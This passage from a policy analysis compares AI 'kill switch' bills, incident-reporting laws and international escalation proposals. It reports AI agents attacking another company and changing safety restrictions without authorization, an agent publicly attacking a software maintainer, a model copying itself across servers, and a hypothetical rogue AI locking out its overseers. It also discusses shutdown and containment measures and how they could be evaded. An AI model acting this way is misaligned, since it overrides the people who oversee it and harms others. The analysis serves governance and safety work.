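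OpenAI could also argue about the word "goal". The bill refers to an unintended goal, so OpenAI could again reply that only the agents' methods were unauthorized. The July attack would easily fit the looser description in Rozen (2026), *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, which calls a loss-of-control scenario a risky action that the developer did not intend. But the bill's own examples of loss of control include changing safety restrictions without authorization, which counts against OpenAI's reply.

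Lieu and Moran say their bill addresses the problems this incident caused (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). But the draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain why its wording fits the incident so badly.

Some exclusion for testing is necessary, because otherwise every experiment on whether a model resists shutdown could count as an emergency, and developers might stop running such experiments. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has a narrower exclusion that covers only a model deceiving its developer during an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior. Drafters could also limit the exclusion to the test environment, so that anything a system does to a computer not listed in the test's registration counts as an incident.

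### How other laws and proposals compare

Two more bills in Congress would give emergency powers to the Secretary of Commerce. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan, a Democrat, wrote with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The SAFE AI Act is a newer bipartisan proposal, whose sponsors published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later.

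| Text | Indicator | Threshold | Certifier | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Incidents involving large commercial AI systems | Any of four listed incidents | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary may order a slowdown or shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July version) | Risk from a frontier model | "Imminent catastrophic risk": at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary may restrict the model for 45 or 90 days |
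| SAFE AI Act (outline and draft) | Danger from a frontier model | "Serious and immediate danger" | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary may order a halt |
| California's recommendations | Danger from an AI model | "An emergency" | The state | State may order an immediate shutdown |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Critical safety incidents | Usually death or injury | The developer, at first | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
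| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incidents | Incidents listed in the act | The developer, at first | Report within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incidents | Serious harm or disruption; the Code adds weight theft | The developer, at first | Report within 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| China's National Emergency Response Plan | Emergencies, including AI security | None specific to AI | Government officials | Response graded by severity |

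The harshest responses in the table have the vaguest thresholds. SB 53 requires only a report but defines fairly closely what developers must report. The proposals that would let an official shut down a model depend on words such as "danger" and "emergency". The denial inequality implies that the harshest responses should have the clearest thresholds, but here the companies with the most to lose also have the most room to argue. However, such broad words, like WHO's broad definition of an emergency, also cover dangers that nobody foresaw.

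The FRONTIER bill compensates for its vague threshold with strict procedure. A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days, and it can continue only if the Secretary makes a new finding. Every order must state what would end it. At a hearing, the Secretary has the burden of proving that the order is justified. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date and does not assign the burden of proof.

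Representative Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act's power "targeted emergency authority" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would let the Secretary issue emergency orders almost at once, but that most other measures, including government evaluators working inside AI companies, would take effect only after 18 months. For over a year, the Secretary might therefore have the power to stop a model without the staff who could best establish whether it was dangerous.

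Hashim and colleagues also describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require a company to get a license before releasing an advanced model. A regulator with doubts about a new model could keep it unreleased by withholding approval, without declaring an emergency. But the license would offer little protection against a model that escapes during training or testing.

Besides the shutdown power, California's November 18 recommendations propose wider incident reporting, verified shutdown plans and the authority to cap the use of AI systems in designing their own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The governor's summary does not define an emergency or name the official who would declare one. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January,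 according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), so legislators still have time to add a definition and name an official.

China's National Emergency Response Plan, revised in early 2025, mentions AI security alongside hazards such as epidemics and cyberattacks. China grades emergencies at up to four levels of severity, but the plan gives no AI-specific threshold for any of them, so a foreign government could not use the plan to predict when Beijing would declare an AI emergency.

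### Whether weight theft counts before anyone is harmed

Under California's SB 53, the theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's best model, the developer would have no duty to report the theft under that clause until someone was killed or injured, and it might never learn that the stolen copy was responsible. The clause on loss of control has the same condition, so the July attack would not have met it either.

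The codified law, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so the deadline depends on what the developer knows. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee described the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself. That deadline would be harder for a developer to extend, but it would penalize one that honestly hadn't noticed the incident.

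New York's RAISE Act has a much shorter deadline of 72 hours, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. In the version legislators passed in June 2025, weight theft counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, so it is doubtful that theft alone still counts.

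The FRONTIER bill is clearer because it treats unauthorized access to weights, or their removal, as a reportable incident whether or not anyone is harmed. But the Secretary could restrict a model only if there were an imminent catastrophic risk, so a theft would trigger a mild response first and a severe one only with further evidence.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But the Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights or a model's copying of its own weights, within five days. A developer that has not signed could argue that a theft with no known victims is not a serious incident under the Act.

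The AI Kill Switch Act covers a model that gains unauthorized access to its own weights but does not list theft of the weights by outsiders. The omission is defensible for a shutdown power, since stopping the developer's service would not stop a copy on the thief's computers. It is harder to justify for the bill's reporting duty, which uses the same list.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

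On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide until July 1. The government had never before enforced export controls against an AI model already in use, according to *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Small Wars Journal's summary of an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein.

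No published trigger specified when the government would take such a step, and the two sides disagreed about nearly everything. The government said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that enabled a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the vulnerability was narrow, already known to regulators and present in competing models. Lawyers could also dispute whether using a model over the internet counts as an "export", because existing law does not settle it. The administration's open hostility to Anthropic also gave people a reason to question the government's motives.

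Rozenshtein concluded that the government had enormous power over frontier AI and no standard for using it. LawAI, a legal research institute, objected that officials had improvised with laws not designed for frontier AI and had given the company no due process. It considered this a serious problem even if the decision was right.

Defenders could point to the danger and the lack of a better law. Lieu and Moran, for example, say the models' hacking abilities were so advanced that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law". Anthropic's Amodei had argued days earlier that the government should be able to stop dangerous models, though with safeguards against arbitrary use.

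The order took effect despite all these disputes, which shows that a government can impose a severe response on a company within its reach without a finding that both sides accept. It could not do the same to a rival state. Neutral observers also had two incompatible accounts and no independent test for choosing between them.

Such a test would not have been difficult to design. Outside laboratories could have tried the same jailbreak on Anthropic's models and on competitors' models to check the claim that the others had the same weakness. If the competitors' models did have it, a fair rule would have restricted all the models or none.

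The AI Kill Switch Act probably would not have covered this case, although its sponsors present it as a remedy. Someone had shown that a model could be misused, but the model had not sabotaged a shutdown, concealed anything or caused mass harm. The FRONTIER bill fits better because it applies to risks as well as incidents. It would also make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so they could no longer use export law for that purpose.

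### Objections to shutdown powers

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that it remains "dangerously unclear" who pulls the trigger, what it shuts off and when it is justified. The AI Kill Switch Act specifies who pulls the trigger. It allows measures ranging from slowing a system to switching it off, but its only guidance on which incident calls for which measure is that the response be proportionate.

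Feldgoise and colleagues explain why a fixed answer would be difficult to write. Blocking one user's access may stop a criminal misusing a commercial model, but an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once. Whoever issues the order has to know the incident's source and who controls the relevant equipment. The AI Kill Switch Act directs its orders to the company that operates the model, but that company may not control the computers an escaped copy is using.

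Vague powers are also easier to abuse. An administration could shut down, or threaten to shut down, a company that had criticized it. The FRONTIER bill's written findings and expiry dates would make this harder to do and easier to expose. But a developer could lose its lead in 45 days, and a court that later ruled the order unlawful could not restore the lost time.

An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that mandatory kill switches would create new security holes, and compares them to the Clipper Chip. The US government promoted that chip in the 1990s to encrypt telephone calls while letting officials with a warrant listen in, but abandoned it after a researcher found a flaw. The article instead recommends mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules.

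The comparison is only partly fair. The Clipper Chip relied on keys held by the government, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act leaves the switch with the company, which can presumably turn off its own service already. Still, a reliable switch for a model that hospitals and banks depend on would attract attackers, and a forged shutdown order could do serious damage. When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure and measures such as moving essential services to a backup system or an earlier model.

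The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further. It opens by imagining a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out the people trying to stop it. A switch that ran on those servers would then be useless. This is a good argument for a separate switch, such as one that cuts the servers' power or network connection, but a weak argument for having none.

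Supporters reply that no law currently guarantees that developers can shut down their models. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", because customers will trust systems that someone can stop. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters favored requiring the capability. These arguments support making companies build a shutdown switch, but they do not establish which events should require or allow an official to use it.

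### Measurement and judgment

| Clause | How a certifier would decide | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute worth over $100 million | Chip records and market prices | Fact: how much computing went into the model |
| Unauthorized copying of weights | Logs and a comparison of files | Fact: whether the weights left |
| 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | A count, then a judgment about the cause | Fact: whether the AI system caused the harm |
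| Unauthorized access by a model to its own weights | Access logs and permissions | Classification: what the developer had authorized |
| Concealment of an "intention" | Interpretation of the model's reasoning and conduct | Classification: concealment or error |
| Pursuit of an unintended goal | Comparison of instructions with conduct | Classification: wrong goal or wrong method |
| "Imminent catastrophic risk" or "serious and immediate danger" | A forecast by officials | Classification and authority: how great a risk, and who may say so |

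A death count is harder to dispute than a forecast of deaths, but it comes too late to prevent them. Economic damage may take months to add up, so a trigger set at $100 million in losses could fire long after an escaped model had spread. The developer could still blame an outside hacker or a customer's careless instructions.

A forecast can come early enough to prevent a catastrophe, but nobody can prove it was right. If the Secretary shuts down a model and no catastrophe follows, officials will credit the order and the company will insist there was never any danger. An official who ordered the shutdown for political reasons could also claim to have prevented a catastrophe, and nobody could disprove it.

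The clause on unauthorized copying of weights avoids both problems better than any other in the table, because investigators can often confirm such copying before anyone is hurt. But in none of these texts is copying alone enough to halt anything. Legislators could at least attach a short, automatic measure to it, such as an inspection and a freeze on access to the affected systems.

California has begun to create bodies that could check the evidence for such measures. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The FRONTIER bill would use similar organizations and require them to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. But each of the largest developers would hire its own assessor, and a company that dislikes a finding could choose a more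 lenient one next time. The FRONTIER bill would also require a federal watchdog to report every year on whether the assessors are independent of the AI industry.

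## Proposals for international protocols and for who certifies

A shutdown order under national law applies in only one country. If copies of an escaped model are running in several countries, their governments need a shared way to decide whether to act together. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed proposal, an escalation framework with eight criteria. Gomez and colleagues narrowed these down from 27 candidates drawn from AI laws, incident databases and other industries' rules. They dropped intent, for example, because assessors can rarely establish it when they first hear of an incident.

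### Eight questions in sequence

Assessors work through the questions until they reach one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means that an international response is needed, "alert" that other countries get information or support, and "discard" that no international response is needed.

1. Did an AI system help to cause the incident? If assessors are fairly sure it did not, they discard the incident. If they are unsure, they keep it and gather more evidence.
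2. Does the incident fall in an excluded field, such as military use? The framework proposes no exclusions.
3. Has one of three especially dangerous events occurred? If so, escalate immediately.
4. Does the incident share a cause with another from roughly the past 30 to 90 days? If so, assess them together.
5. Has harm reached level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale? If so, escalate.
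6. Do countries need to work together to contain the incident or warn others? If so, escalate.
7. Does permanent harm have consequences in other countries that call for coordination? If so, escalate.
8. Was this a near miss that could have reached level 4 and could happen to other developers or countries? If so, issue an alert. If not, discard.

The events in the third question lead to escalation before anyone has been hurt, much as one case of smallpox obliges a government to notify WHO:

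- An AI system has given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone has taken the weights of a model that could significantly increase the risk of misuse, and nobody has confirmed that the copy is contained.
- The developer has no confirmed ability to intervene in, correct or shut down the system.

These are much narrower than "loss of control" or "imminent catastrophic risk", but people could still dispute what qualifies. A developer could admit that someone stole its weights but deny that the model was dangerous enough to count. Agreeing on a list of covered models in advance would prevent that dispute.

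When assessors consider permanent harm, they start from the worst outcome consistent with the first reports and lower the estimate if later evidence supports doing so. This prevents a party from delaying escalation simply because the facts are unclear. But a party facing a suspension could fairly object that a worst case is not a finding, so the method is better suited to warnings than to severe responses.

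### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues applied the questions to ten incidents and to invented variations on them.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Cyber-espionage by Chinese-linked hackers using Claude Code; sexualized deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian military intelligence influence campaign; the seeding of AI training data with Russian disinformation |
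| Alert (2) | An exposed database of AI agents' accounts; an AI agent's public attack on a software maintainer |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in India; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The attack on the maintainer was the test's loss-of-control case. In February 2026, after a maintainer of a public software project rejected an AI agent's code, the agent researched the maintainer and published a post accusing them of bias. Gomez and colleagues decided that this did not call for immediate escalation, because the agent had stayed within its intended environment and its developer could still intervene. But nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, so it is hard to see how anyone could have confirmed that the developer could intervene. Read literally, the third question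 required the case to be escalated.

An alert was a sensible result, since an international mobilization over one hostile blog post would have been absurd. But the assessors relied on their judgment to reach it, and a rival government could have insisted on the literal reading. Drafters would also have to decide whether an ability to intervene counts when the developer does not know that it needs to. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was able to stop its agents, but for about a week it did not know that they had attacked another company.

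The assessors also applied their own rules inconsistently. They discarded the case of the Israeli targeting systems because of a military exclusion, although the framework excludes no field. They estimated that this case would otherwise have reached level 5, the highest in the test. They also gave conflicting reasons for escalating the Grok deepfakes. In one passage they cited the severity threshold, but in another they said that the harm did not reach level 4 in any category and that they escalated the case because the harm had spread across borders. If one team was inconsistent in a calm review, governments with opposing interests will disagree about how to apply the rules.

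The exposed database shows the problem with triggers that require actual harm. Security researchers got into it in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens for AI agents' accounts. The platform secured it within hours, so the actual harm reached only level 2 or 3. Only the near-miss question flagged the incident, because the assessors thought a malicious intruder could have caused level 4 or 5 harm.

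Gomez and colleagues consider this problem worst for stolen model weights and help with weapons, because developers cannot see the harm that follows. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado recommend working out who can observe each stage of an incident before setting the threshold. Developers will not always be the right observers. For example, intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaign, which left no sign in any developer's systems.

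The argument about weight theft is convincing, but the test adds little to it, because none of the ten incidents involved stolen weights. The incidents also overlap, since the poisoning of training data was part of the Russian campaign. More importantly, the same people wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the answers, and none of them stood to lose from the result. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently, and suggest exercises with a wider group. Separate teams from rival governments could assess the same files, and the share of cases on which they agreed would directly measure how disputable the criteria are.

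The framework supplies indicators and thresholds for a trigger, but it does not specify who would certify the trigger by answering the eight questions or what a country must do after an escalation.

### Red lines

Several groups have proposed "red lines", meaning things that no AI system should do or be able to do. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading scientists from China, the United States and other countries. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agreed in Beijing, proposes red lines against autonomous replication or improvement, seeking power, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, serious autonomous cyberattacks, and misleading designers or regulators about any of these.

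Under the statement, governments would register powerful models, and developers would have to demonstrate that their systems will not cross the lines. An international audit would determine whether a country's regulations met global standards, and access to global markets would depend on the result. A country would therefore face a penalty for weak regulation rather than for a particular emergency. Such an audit could take months.

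Three of the five lines, including the one on replication, refer to what a system is "able to" do, so a laboratory test could cross them even if no system escaped. When Qwen3.6-27B copied itself through servers in four countries, an objector could have called that a breach. The researchers could have replied that they had approved the experiment and that the statement prohibits copying without human approval. An emergency trigger would need to specify whether it covers the ability or the event.

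IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the same group's September 2024 meeting in Venice, proposed that national AI safety authorities commit to incident reporting, "tripwires" and contingency plans. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) says the participants wanted preparations because the risks could emerge at any time. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes an international body that would make sure states adopted these measures. But if each national authority decided whether its own tripwires had been met, the government with the most to lose would also be the certifier. The international body could confirm that a tripwire existed without having any say in whether an event had met it.

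The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. More than 300 scientists, policymakers and other experts supported it, according to Chatham House. The call left governments to choose the lines, the certifier and the penalties. With less than a month to go, governments show no sign of meeting the deadline.

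Supporters were still working on basic questions this year. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes closed sessions on how diplomats might set measurable and enforceable thresholds. In July, GPD (2026), a civil society group, urged governments to commit to red lines. Its examples were mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and manipulative AI, which barely overlap with the scientists' list. Groups can therefore agree on the need for "red lines" but disagree about which events should count.

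In more than 1,500 written submissions made before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI in summer 2026, most groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked building their own capacity first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The United States took part in the dialogue only at working level, and its representative emphasized adoption and economic growth.

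The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September is a more direct step towards an emergency procedure. It needs no joint certifier, because each government decides for itself when to send a warning. This made the channel easier to agree on, but it also lets a government stay silent about an embarrassing incident.

### Ready-made agreements

Chatham House proposes that governments draft agreements now and adopt them when a crisis creates the political will. It cites as a precedent a US-led plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. The text was ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. For AI, the drafts would contain red lines, and crossing one would activate procedures such as threat reporting. Governments could select the parts that fitted the crisis.

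Each government would also prepare emergency powers that activate automatically under conditions set in advance. Officials could then demand data quickly, restrict an AI system temporarily and open international crisis channels, subject to limits set by courts. National AI safety institutes would act as technical authorities. Chatham House does not draft the conditions, and the powers would activate automatically only after someone rules that a condition has been met.

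Its account of past crises suggests when others would accept that ruling. Governments cooperated after the 2008 financial crisis partly because the harm was shared and its causes were fairly clear. They cooperated much less over COVID-19, when they disputed the origin of the virus and could blame particular countries. An escaped model would probably be more like COVID-19, because investigators would trace it to one developer in one country. Chatham House recommends joint investigations by several countries, which would at least prevent the accused from dismissing the result as one rival's opinion.

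### A treaty without a veto

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence, has gone furthest in drafting rules for who decides. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of the institute's leaders, would create an international agency with an Executive Council of 15 states. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have permanent seats but no veto.

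The Council could approve an inspection of a suspected site with eight votes, and the host state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The Council could also find by majority vote that a state had broken the treaty, and order that state to give up AI hardware. Exemptions that loosen the rules would need a two-thirds majority, or ten votes if every member votes, so it would be easier to restrict AI development than to permit more of it.

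The draft also lets officials act before the Council votes. If delay would create a security risk, the agency's Director-General can change the limit on training compute immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The agency can also pause a training run if monitoring reveals "worrisome" capabilities or behavior. A pause would be quick, but a developer could easily dispute what counts as worrisome.

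The draft is much harder to dispute on intent, because it assumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. An accuser therefore has to prove only the size of the training run. Another clause partly restores the veto by requiring the inspected state to approve the inspectors. The agency is supposed to keep lists of approved people, but a state could obstruct an inspection by rejecting most of the names.

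The draft treaty requires the least certification for its most severe response. Under *Article XII*, any member state with "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty may take "protective actions". These include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware, even in countries that never joined. Such actions are supposed to be a last resort, but in an emergency a state need not try sanctions first. The state must publish a statement of the action's purpose and targets, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

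The drafters consider an unauthorized superintelligence as dangerous as a nuclear war, and if they are right, waiting for eight votes could be fatal. But the acting state may be the target's main rival, in which case it would be accuser, certifier and enforcer at once. A later ruling that the evidence was weak would not undo the destruction of a data center. Other members promise not to treat a "measured" action as provocative, but the target will certainly dispute that the action was measured. At a minimum, the acting state could be required to give its evidence to neutral institutes before attacking.

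### Sorting accidents from adversaries

Gruetzemacher, by contrast, would require more certainty for more severe responses. He sorts containment measures into three classes. Class 0 affects at most one data center, Class 1 shuts down larger parts of the computing and network infrastructure, and Class 2 cuts power and other critical services. He proposes automatic circuit breakers for accidents, which would operate within companies, within countries or internationally, but he would have officials authorize each step against a hostile AI system.

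Someone therefore has to decide whether an incident is an accident, which reintroduces the question of intent. Gruetzemacher describes a case in which many AI systems interact in ways that look hostile, though none of them planned it. Officials may restart the network while hidden copies survive if they mistake a hostile system for an accident, or keep essential services offline unnecessarily if they make the opposite mistake. His framework does not cover detection or verification, so it does not settle who makes this decision.

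Drafters could avoid it at the start by making the first response the same short, automatic isolation in both cases. Investigators could then study the cause before anyone restored the connection. Gruetzemacher similarly recommends restarting systems in a diagnostic "safe mode" after a circuit breaker has tripped.

### Five kinds of certifier

| Certifier | Speed | Independence | Access to evidence | Exposure to a veto |
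|---|---|---|---|---|
| One official | Hours to days | Depends on who can appoint and dismiss the official | Whatever the law or the parties provide | No formal veto, but the official can stay silent |
| Expert committee | Days to months | Good if members do not represent governments | Usually depends on what the parties submit | A divided committee can block a finding if its consent is required |
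| Automatic measure | Seconds to hours | High once the parties have set the threshold | Needs a reading that no party controls | None during the emergency |
| Court | Weeks to years | Often high at home, but disputed between states | Can compel evidence within its jurisdiction | A state can reject its jurisdiction |
| Quorum of institutes from rival states | Days | Opposing biases may cancel out | Depends on what each state allows | Depends on the voting rule |

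An automatic measure is the best certifier where a suitable reading exists, as it does in stock markets. For AI, a computer can check whether two files match or whether a copy stopped within an hour of a shutdown request, but it cannot find a hidden server or decide who is responsible for one. A court is the least suitable certifier for starting a response, because the emergency could be over before it ruled. It could still order compensation for a developer after a mistaken suspension, making honest errors less costly.

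Relying on a single official to certify an emergency is a serious weakness when the states involved are rivals. WHO's Director-General can act quickly partly because the resulting recommendations are not binding. Governments would fight much harder over the appointment of an official who could stop their companies' training. They would accept an expert committee more easily, but they would fight over its membership too if they chose the members.

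A quorum of institutes is more promising because the accused party has a representative in it. Access is the main obstacle. Chatham House considers it impossible for China to accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. In some cases, institutes could avoid this by using evidence from the outside server, or by comparing weights on an offline computer that prints only a score.

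Neutral countries could supply some of the institutes, but would have to strengthen them first. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules in jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the European Union. Almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions had a binding law requiring model developers to undergo evaluation. An international agreement would need to give these institutes access rights that their own governments have not given them.

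### Unanimity or two of three

Suppose the three institutes in the sample clause come from the United States, China and a neutral country, and the first two always support their own side. The votes might then go as follows.

| Situation | US vote | Chinese vote | Neutral vote | If all three must agree | If two must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American model found, neutral institute convinced | No | Yes | Yes | No finding | Finding |
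| Chinese model found, neutral institute convinced | Yes | No | Yes | No finding | Finding |
| American model found, neutral institute not convinced | No | Yes | No | No finding | No finding |
| Either model found, but both rivals want to keep training | No | No | Yes | No finding | No finding |

If all three must agree, each rival can block any finding against its own developers. A government then risks very little by joining, but it gains equally little protection from the other side. If two are enough, either rival can be outvoted, so the agreement can bind both of them. Under both rules, two leaders that prefer to continue their race can block a finding together, as the last row shows.

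Partisan voting also removes most of the accuracy a quorum is supposed to provide. When the rivals' votes cancel out, the neutral institute decides alone. In the earlier example, a finding by one institute was right only 31% of the time, compared with 89% when two of three independent institutes agreed. The neutral institute would face heavy pressure, because a faction that captured it would control every disputed case.

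Five institutes would work better, with three from different neutral countries and any three votes enough for a finding. The rivals' votes would still cancel out, but two of the three neutral institutes would have to agree, which would restore the 89% figure if they judged independently. The three neutral institutes together could also make a finding that both rivals opposed. However, Chatham House notes that many countries without frontier developers depend on the United States or China for AI technology, so these institutes might be less independent than they looked.

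Governments are also less likely to accept the more effective rules. A government that leads in AI has the most to lose from a suspension and will prefer a veto, while one that is behind will be happier with majority voting. The United States, which rejected the WHO amendments, seems very unlikely to let three smaller countries halt its companies' training for 14 days.

The graduated response described earlier could have a different voting rule for each step. One institute could start an inspection, a majority could impose a two-day suspension, and only a unanimous vote could extend it. Governments would then risk being outvoted only on measures they could tolerate. However, the accused side could end any suspension after two days by voting against an extension, even if the danger continued. Such an agreement would mainly give inspectors time and put their findings on record.

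### How much to leave to human judgment

The test on ten incidents supports keeping people involved, since the assessors' judgment prevented an international escalation over a blog post. People can also recognize dangers that the drafters did not foresee, and someone has to be accountable for a mistaken decision. These reasons matter more when the response is more severe, which is why Gruetzemacher would rarely automate the shutdown of critical infrastructure.

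The main argument against giving certifiers discretion is speed. Gomez and colleagues point out that failures can spread between AI systems faster than governments can deliberate, since coordination across borders takes hours or days. Certifiers with discretion also become targets for lobbying, threats or deception, and they can avoid making a difficult finding.

The two arguments apply to different steps. People are most useful for deciding what the evidence means. Once the institutes have made a finding, a further vote on whether to begin the agreed response adds delay and gives the losing side another chance to block it. This is a further reason to start the first, mild response automatically.

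The automatic part would also need a rule for what happens when it fails. Gruetzemacher recommends that a circuit breaker disconnect the system if someone tampers with the breaker. In data centers, this rule would stop an intruder from escaping a shutdown by disabling the monitors. But it would also let a rival halt a developer's training by sabotaging a sensor. The disconnection should therefore cover only the affected site and end as soon as inspectors have replaced the equipment and checked the machines.
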